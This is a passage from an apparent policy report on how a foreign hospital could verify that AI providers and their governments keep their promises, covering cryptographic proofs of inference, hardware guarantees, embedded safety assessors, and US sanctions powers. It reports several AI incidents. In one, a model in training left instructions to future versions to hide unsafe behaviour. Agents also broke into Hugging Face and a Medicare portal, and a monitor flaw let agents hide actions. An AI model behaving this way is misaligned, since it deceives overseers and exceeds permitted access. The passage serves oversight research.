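which takes 75 million. If C is right, the two sides always agree. If even one entry of C is wrong, they agree only by bad luck. When the numbers in r come from a finite number system with p elements, the chance of that is at most 1 in p, and p can be enormous. Modern proof systems apply related tests to every layer of a model, and arrange them so that the checker never has to see A or B.

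In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that proving a request of 4,096 tokens to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, took 92.5 seconds on one chip and cost 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for the hospital's 200,000 prescriptions a year would cost at most about $12,800. Across the paper's tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proofs took 500,000 times as much computing as ordinary inference. Technical progress explains only part of the difference. Their estimate used an older system, zkLLM, and assumed that each proof covered a single token. Solberg finds that Sable is only 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, which makes sense only if each zkLLM proof covered about 2,000 tokens, so the 2025 estimate was too high even for the older system.

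Sable still has serious limits. It proves the outputs of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the results of ordinary computer arithmetic can vary with the software and with how many requests the machine handles at once. This version and the original have the same first choice of token 86.3 per cent of the time, so the provider would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, and the hospital would have to test it separately. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, and the hospital would process that many prescriptions in five weeks. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models.

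Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg also describes, hides the weights and works on a much larger model, the 400-billion-weight Llama 4 Maverick. By default, though, a proof checks only one token, and a provider can cut a reply short and pass it off as complete. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same prompt on an eight-chip server.

A proof that a particular model produced an answer cannot show that the provider kept the notes in the prompt private. The proof would still be valid if the provider had stored copies of the prompt.

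### Re-running a sample

An auditor with a copy of the weights could instead re-run some of the hospital's past requests and compare the answers. The hospital can choose the sample itself because it has its own record of what it sent and received. If the provider used a cheaper model for 20 per cent of requests, and a re-run always exposed the swap, checking 14 requests at random would give a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. But if somebody altered a single prescription out of 200,000, the auditor would have to re-run 190,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

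The auditor also needs the weights, the full text and the random numbers the model used. Song points out that the customer of a closed model never has these. Even an auditor who has them must tolerate small differences caused by computer arithmetic, and a provider might be able to hide light compression among those differences.

Some newer methods combine sampling with cryptography. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation, then reveals only those along a selected path through the network. For a small Llama model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. The checker learns much less than from a full proof, because it examines only the selected path.

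Under Song's method, the provider proves randomly chosen blocks of the calculation and can serve its normal model. If half the work is bad, the chance that 40 blocks all miss it is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But a provider could prepare many proofs in private and publish one that misses the bad work. To allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts, Song requires 105 blocks from each of three pools, or 315 in all. Lowering the tolerated share of bad work from just under 50 per cent to just under 10 raises the total to 2,073 blocks, which takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

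At the method's default setting, a provider could skip nearly half the work on every reply and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, spoil more than half of the work, so the method would probably catch a provider that is cutting costs. But it explicitly excludes small changes made to an answer after the provider has done the full calculation, which is how someone would tamper with one patient's prescription. It is also far from practical for large models, since one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of chip time.

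### Checking work that nobody declared

The methods described so far cover only the work the provider discloses. To know that nobody is using an unreleased model against it, the hospital also has to find out what else the provider's chips are doing and whether the provider has undisclosed chips.

Baker and colleagues studied this problem for agreements between states. They divide it into checking that declared work is what the developer says it is, testing whether the declared models meet the rules, accounting for all the chips in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. The first check is enough to show that a provider ran the promised model, but showing that it ran nothing else requires more. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own.

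| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 | What is missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they run | Versions exist, but are probably not secure enough | Openly vetted designs, and a way to check a finished chip against its design |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware | The devices, and a way to tell whether the data match the declared work |
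| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, while trusted chips re-run samples | Could fit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems | Models of how much power a job should use, and tests for faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to set up | Whether people involved in a violation would talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple and precedented | Whether staff could lie convincingly |
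| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the developer or state | Precedented, and possible without consent | Hard for third parties to verify |

A developer that wants to cheat will look for the method least likely to be caught. If a scheme would catch false declarations 90 per cent of the time but hidden data centres only 20 per cent, the developer will build a hidden data centre, and the chance of catching it will be 20 per cent. Adding a second layer of verification helps mainly where the first is weak. In this case, a second, independent layer that also caught 20 per cent of hidden data centres would raise the chance to 36 per cent.

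Baker and colleagues conclude that the three layers based on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper drew on 18 expert interviews but had no formal peer review. By early 2025, researchers had done little or no work on most of the problems they list. One family of devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 140 H100 chips.

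Even the complete scheme would leave the hospital exposed, because it covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, and an attack on one hospital's network would need far fewer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous at a small scale. They think chip features and network taps might detect such use, but sensors and the people-based layers, which are the closest to ready, probably would not.

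### Guarantees built into hardware

Aarne and Petrie propose hardware that could enforce promises as well as check them. Each AI chip would work alongside a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report what the chip had done, or stop it from running anything that broke an agreed set of rules. Changing the rules would require signatures from all or a large share of the participating states.

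The most attractive use for a dependent is "controlled deployment", in which a leading state puts its model on other countries' machines. In theory, the leading state could not take the model back or see how those countries used it, and they could not copy the weights. But the dependent would still have to ask for the next model, and the trusted hardware this requires does not yet exist.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "sovereignty guarantee", by which a leading state would assure weaker ones that its AI development won't threaten their security. The leading state would promise either not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new non-nuclear weapons that threaten those states. Such a guarantee is attractive to a leading state because it could keep most of the benefits of being ahead.

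Aarne and Petrie raise strong objections to their own idea. Some threats to nuclear deterrents, such as very advanced missile defence, are foreseeable, but ruling out unforeseen ones would eventually mean monitoring a country's entire research system. The second version of their idea might require an AI-controlled drone that could tell defence from attack and refuse to attack, which they count among their most speculative suggestions. By the time an unforeseen weapon appears, weaker states may also be too far behind to do much about a broken promise. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that these states may prefer to bargain early, while they still have leverage, for limits on the leader's advantage or a share in its technology.

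The first version would do little for Portugal. Portugal has no nuclear weapons and relies mainly on America's, so an American promise to respect other countries' deterrents hardly protects it from the United States. Neither version promises continued service, so the United States could fully keep either promise and still cut off the hospital's model.

States would also need to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie warn that a subtle weakness in a design can be hard to spot afterwards, and suggest that rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a backdoor in the other. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the pair, provided the blocs did not collude. But either bloc could presumably disable the device by changing its own processor's output.

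### China's questions to Nvidia

In 2025 China suspected an American chip that it depended on. On 31 July, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for advanced chips to carry tracking features, and to claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor or kill switch, and argued that adding one would help hackers.

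The regulator may have had other motives, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chip makers. But members of Congress did call for location verification. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring it for export-controlled AI chips, chiefly to catch smuggling.

One way to verify a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must have come from within 500 kilometres. Delays can make a chip seem farther away, but never nearer. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was far from China, as long as nobody had extracted the chip's key and used it elsewhere.

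A location check of this kind does not switch anything off, but Baker and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed permission. A home state that controlled the permissions could cut off a customer by withholding them, and Chinese officials had no easy way to rule out that a chip with the location check also had the licensing feature.

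Nvidia's denial was weak evidence, because a company that had installed a backdoor would have denied it too. Its commercial interests were better evidence, since it could lose customers all over the world if anyone found a backdoor. But that risk restrains only the company, and the regulator was also worried about what the US government might require Nvidia to do.

Nvidia could hardly have proved its denial by letting a laboratory take apart an H20. The chip has tens of billions of transistors, and the laboratory would learn only about the chip it examined. To understand what the transistors do, it would need the full design, which Nvidia would not want Chinese competitors to see. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design as an unsolved problem. Even if the laboratory found a weakness, it might be unable to tell whether somebody had put it there on purpose.

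A clean result would also go out of date, because Nvidia can replace the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. In typical designs, the chip accepts only firmware that its maker has approved. This control is part of the reason the hospital can rely on a chip's signed report, but it also gives China reason to worry. Baker and colleagues suggest that a distrusted maker could transfer the power to approve firmware to someone else. China could then refuse new firmware that it had not examined, but it still could not know what was already in the silicon.

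## Who gets to look inside a developer, and who sees what they find?

China could have bought an H20 chip and cut it open, but an AI developer's training records, unreleased models and list of last month's accidents are not for sale, so someone has to examine them inside the company. A few outsiders began doing this in late 2026. The hospital was not one of them, and what it could learn from their work depended on what the companies let them see and publish.

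### What outside tests cannot reach

Customers can test only the models on sale, so they cannot find failures in newer models that developers are still using only internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that some staff tried an unreleased model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

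Training can also reveal behaviour that the finished model does not show. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If the finished model no longer does this, training may have removed the habit or made the model better at hiding it, and someone who sees only the finished model would struggle to tell which.

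Outsiders learn of an accident only if the victim notices it or the company discloses it. They also can't find out who at the company has read a hospital's notes by questioning the model.

### What each level of access allows

Assessors can get much more than public access to a model without visiting the developer's offices. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR received the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) warned at the start of its published account that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

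Deeper access adds the training data, records of which answers the training rewarded, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Logs of internal use record what the model did in real work, so the assessor worries less that it was behaving well for a test.

| Access | What an assessor can conclude | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves on the questions asked | Abilities behind the safeguards; unreleased models |
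| Pre-release model without safeguards, with its raw reasoning | What the model can do at its most dangerous | How it came to behave as it does, and what it does outside tests |
| Checkpoints, training data and rewards | When a behaviour appeared, and whether training encouraged it | What the model did once staff began using it |
| Logs of internal use and incident records | What the model did in real work | Anything the company did not log |
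| Staff interviews and internal messages | Whether the company follows its own rules, and what the assessor forgot to ask for | Anything staff don't know or won't say |

More access also gives investigators more to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated on site for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses this to argue that the study was incomplete. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators themselves acknowledged the agents' weaknesses.

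### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside the company for weeks or months.

Apollo Research has the largest role of the four. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could spot it in the models' reasoning. They can see relevant code, training data and checkpoints, but only for models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to.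 According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. The two had not yet agreed on the scope of a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

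According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research nonprofit has six weeks on site to judge the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training, which look for behaviour such as deception. The two organisations plan to follow this in early 2027 with about eight weeks on how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and fix problems. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

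None of the four can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches its team, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently dismissed, as saying the company was quietly walking back Altman's promise. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships,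 and that assessors can ask to meet other employees.

The argument escalated in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had read the agreed scope as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale, another safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

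### Why it matters that assessors can report a refusal

An inconclusive report can still be useful if it explains what the company refused to show. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a provider has something serious to hide. A provider with something to hide would refuse an awkward request 80 per cent of the time, say, and an honest one 20 per cent of the time, for ordinary security reasons. If the hospital hears of a refusal, its suspicion should rise to

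0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

If it hears that the provider granted the request, its suspicion should fall to about 3 per cent, but its suspicion stays at 10 per cent if the assessor is not allowed to mention the matter.

Apollo has the right to say that OpenAI withheld or redacted something and to explain how that limits its own conclusions. It can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can say so.

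METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had worse terms at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each had one researcher examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

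### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave one organisation, METR, much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic employees may talk to them almost as freely as to a colleague. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

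Pressure may have helped produce these terms. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

METR still can't see legally privileged documents, the design of the models or customers' data. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries the designs could leak, because evaluators may also work for its rivals. The ban on customer data protects the hospital's patients, because the six evaluators can't read their notes. But it also makes it hard for METR to find out whether anyone at Anthropic has misused those notes.

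Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, but won't have employee-like access.

The company compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. The arrangement also differs in scale. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Six people can still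 find serious problems, as two did at OpenAI in three weeks, but if they don't mention a subject, it may only be because they didn't have time to examine it.

### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026 six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on powerful AI. The White House announced dates for some of the accord's promises on 3 December, after meeting SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the news outlet CNA, each company promised that by 31 December 2026 it would have an outside auditor and an internal team checking the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

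These audits could fill a gap. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that their safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Board committees can also have real power. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked to delay a model. But this came out in a trial, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) complains that outsiders still don't know when or why the committee used its powers.

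The arrangements differ most in what they let outsiders see.

| Assessor | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | Who may publish? | What would a foreign dependent see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Press reports describe it as hired by OpenAI | Apollo, after redactions it can criticise | Two reports, perhaps without the supporting evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | METR, after redactions | Findings about one training run |
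| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Transluce, but not on internal-only models | Findings about the tests, not about unreleased models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Goodfire, though OpenAI's staff come first | Selected lessons |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | METR, after narrow redactions it can criticise | A public report on risks, incidents and practices |
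| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Each company | The announced dates cover no publication | Possibly nothing |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure. But METR accepts access and free use of the models, and it could do little of this work without them, so a company that disliked its findings could still hurt it by withdrawing them.

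### How Britain lost its access and got it back

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is the best-funded government body of its kind, but like a nonprofit, it has relied on developers' consent to test American models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* calls the company's agreements with the British and American institutes voluntary. The agreements gave real access while they lasted. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates.

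On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that, for the first time, the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release, although similar American bodies had tested it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation.

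Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and Business Standard reported that a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is consistent with the institute's test of Astra only if American testers had seen Astra first. The June executive order had already arranged a month of early access for Washington, though a draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

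A delay that lasts beyond a model's launch has the same effect as a ban on pre-release testing. The September request formally only delayed the institute's tests, but on 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would again test models before release. He had lobbied for the change, and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. In an interview carried by NDTV Profit, Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last. He said anyone who relied on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any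 outcome", but he was very confident that Britain could test the latest generation of models.

The institute's expertise stayed the same from August through October, but its access changed because other people changed their minds. It needed the consent of both the developer and the home state, and outsiders could not tell which of the two had kept Mythos 5.1 from it.

If testing also requires the provider's consent, the models missing from the test record may be the most worrying. Britain tested Astra but not Mythos 5.1, a restricted model from a line that Anthropic considers unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nothing suggests that Anthropic feared the result, since it kept the model from everyone abroad. But a foreign ministry that counted only the institute's completed tests would have missed the model it had most reason to worry about. A tester may also soften its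 reports to protect its access. The institute has now seen how quickly access can be lost, but there is no evidence that it has softened its reports.

Portugal has neither a comparable institute nor a king to host American executives. It would have to read whatever Britain chose to publish.

### What the European Commission can demand

Portugal does have the European Commission, which doesn't need a provider's consent to investigate it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It can request documents and information, and it can fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through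 its interface or other technical means, including source code.

Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. That gives the Commission leverage, but withdrawing a model would cut off the hospital. If the US government ordered a provider to refuse a request, the Commission might have to choose between leaving the refusal unpunished and taking away the pharmacists' prescription checker.

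The Act doesn't give the Commission the right to station its own staff inside a developer, as METR has done at Anthropic. It also focuses on models that companies place on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. So the Commission could ask a great deal about the hospital's model, but perhaps little about one that the developer uses only internally.

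Officials must protect trade secrets, so the hospital might never learn that the Commission had sent a request, let alone read the reply. The hospital would have to infer whether the answers were satisfactory from what the Commission did or didn't do next. But the Commission has an advantage over every assessor in the table, because the provider did not choose it.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

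When no outsider can inspect a provider, the states and firms that depend on it rely on it to report its own accidents. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the entry. In late September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

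The 84-day delay involved two failures. For at least the first 44 days, OpenAI did not know what had happened, so it could not have warned anyone, however candid it was. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A company needs some time to establish what happened, but the agency that runs the portal can't check its files or close the hole while it waits.

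The EU has a stricter standard for the second delay. Its voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was probably involved. If the same rule had applied in Australia, and the entry had counted as a serious breach, the government would have heard by 5 September.

OpenAI did report the incident, which is some evidence of good faith, but outsiders can't tell how often it reports accidents because they can't count the ones it doesn't disclose. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The claim is unproven, but a court can order a company to hand over records, which neither the hospital nor any of the four assessors can do.

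Washington's new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. Foreign victims would benefit only if somebody passed the reports on to them.

### Could one evaluator serve everyone?

A developer will never let a thousand hospitals, or every government, examine its records, but it might let six people do so. If they publish what they find, everyone can use it, and far fewer people learn the company's secrets. An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them, which a hospital choosing between providers could hardly do itself. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests for sabotage and deception on Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and on GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

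These evaluators have so far been willing to criticise the companies they examine, though critics object that they depend on those companies. METR and Redwood published flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, and Meinke criticised OpenAI while Apollo was still negotiating with it. The companies have more influence over what evaluators examine than over what they say. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four assessments addresses whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

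The home state is a harder problem. METR, Transluce and Goodfire are American, so an order that binds a provider could bind them too. Foreign evaluators can lose access altogether, as Britain's did. An order like the June directive, which covered even Anthropic's foreign staff, could also remove the foreign members of an American team.

An evaluator chosen by the developer can answer some questions better than others. The embedded assessors mostly ask whether a model might deceive its developer or escape its control. The developer, Washington and the hospital all want to know that, so such an evaluator can serve all three fairly well, as long as it can publish bad news. But the hospital also wants to know whether anyone copied its notes, whether foreigners get a worse model, and whether the provider has obeyed a secret order. In those cases the provider or its home state would be at fault,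 and an evaluator that needs permission from both is poorly placed to find out.

Organizations that depend on a provider could hire their own inspectors. If 10,000 hospitals each paid €500 a year, they could employ 20 inspectors at €250,000 each, a team more than three times the size of METR's at Anthropic, and choose which questions they investigate. The provider would still have to agree to give them access.

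## Can contracts, laws or treaties bind a provider and its government?

The hospitals could write into their contracts a right of entry for their inspectors, a notice period, a ban on copying patients' notes, and damages for any breach. Such terms are useful against a provider tempted to cheat, because a court can make it pay. They are much weaker against an order from the provider's home state, since a company that faces criminal penalties at home will usually break the contract rather than disobey the order.

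### Laws that outrank a contract

Two statutes give the American government most of its power to order a cutoff. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can freeze the American assets of a person or organisation, and American companies must then stop doing business with them. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can forbid the supply of American technology to particular companies, countries or types of user, or for particular uses. It can also revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice", as Chavez points out.

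Sometimes a threat is enough. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a bank that was already appealing against the loss of its Swiss licence. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

Other laws give the government access to data. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, explains that the CLOUD Act can require an American provider to disclose any records within its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. A data centre in Lisbon therefore doesn't protect the hospital if the American parent company can retrieve the files. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel a provider to help it secretly spy on foreigners abroad. That authority lapsed in June 2026 during a dispute over its renewal,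 but collection under existing certifications can continue into 2027. Under a separate executive order, American agencies can also tap foreign networks without asking any provider.

Governments around the world sent Microsoft 27,412 law-enforcement requests for data in the second half of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk*. Microsoft rejected a fifth of them. It handed over content such as emails or photographs from consumer accounts in roughly 1,400 cases, or 5 per cent. Readers can learn little about espionage from these figures, because American law lets companies report national-security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay.

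David Newman, a national-security lawyer who spoke to journalists alongside a Microsoft executive, argued that American law contains no standing "kill switch". He said that sanctions and export controls have overwhelmingly targeted adversaries, and that any attempt to cut off partners' existing access would end up in court. He is right that no single law provides such a switch. But the June directive cut off partners, and Anthropic obeyed it the same evening, so a later court ruling could not have prevented the interruption.

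### The prosecutor's email

In 2025 a US sanction against one official disrupted email at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. On 6 February President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and citizens of certain allies. The Treasury sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor, over the court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, as *Life under sanctions* recounts.

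Microsoft told Danish journalists that it had been in touch with the International Criminal Court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Brad Smith, the company's president, made the same denial, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both denials could be true even if Microsoft had forced the disconnection, because they were about service to the court, not Khan's account. The British government still offered Microsoft's denial as reassurance when a parliamentarian asked how it would stop foreign companies from unexpectedly withdrawing public-sector software. It replied that it understood Microsoft had strongly denied blocking Khan, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

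In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further. He told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He compared the court to Parliament's own digital service, which decides who can use parliamentary email. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later asked for the record to be changed. Chavez writes that the company corrected the testimony as inaccurate, after reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose all service.

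If those reports are right, the court disconnected its own prosecutor so that the rest of its staff could keep their email. The episode also suggests that a cutoff can be easy to notice but hard to attribute. Khan noticed immediately that his account didn't work, but almost nine months after the first reports, Microsoft was still giving Parliament an inaccurate account of who had made the decision. A dependent that can't tell whether its provider or the provider's home state caused a cutoff doesn't know whom to negotiate with, or whether a different American provider would be any safer.

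### When the list grew

By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the International Criminal Court's 18 judges. One of them, Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, described the effects in NPR's *What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge* (2026). She lost services from American companies at random, including her Alexa voice assistant. Banks cancelled her Dutch and Canadian credit cards. AXA, the French company that insures the court's staff, refused to pay her medical claims, although she says the sanctions did not legally require it to refuse. She and two other judges went to court in June, but she was still living with the restrictions more than a year after the United States sanctioned her.

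Companies like AXA have reason to be cautious. A foreign company can be liable if it causes an American one to break the sanctions, for instance by sending a payment through a New York bank. Washington can also sanction a foreign company for materially supporting someone on the list. In August the United States designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian web-hosting collective that it accused of serving violent militants. The collective wasn't a designated terrorist group in Italy, but it lost its internet domain, its PayPal account and an account at an Italian bank. It announced its closure within days, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026).

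The United States sanctioned the ICC itself on 9 October. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes licences issued the same day that reduced the immediate effect. One lets American companies maintain or wind down most ordinary dealings with the court until 7 April 2027. Those 180 days would be more than enough for Hospital A but about three months too short for Hospital B. The State Department has said it may adjust the licence depending on whether the court's member countries make "meaningful progress" on American concerns, so the United States can also use the grace period to bargain with them.

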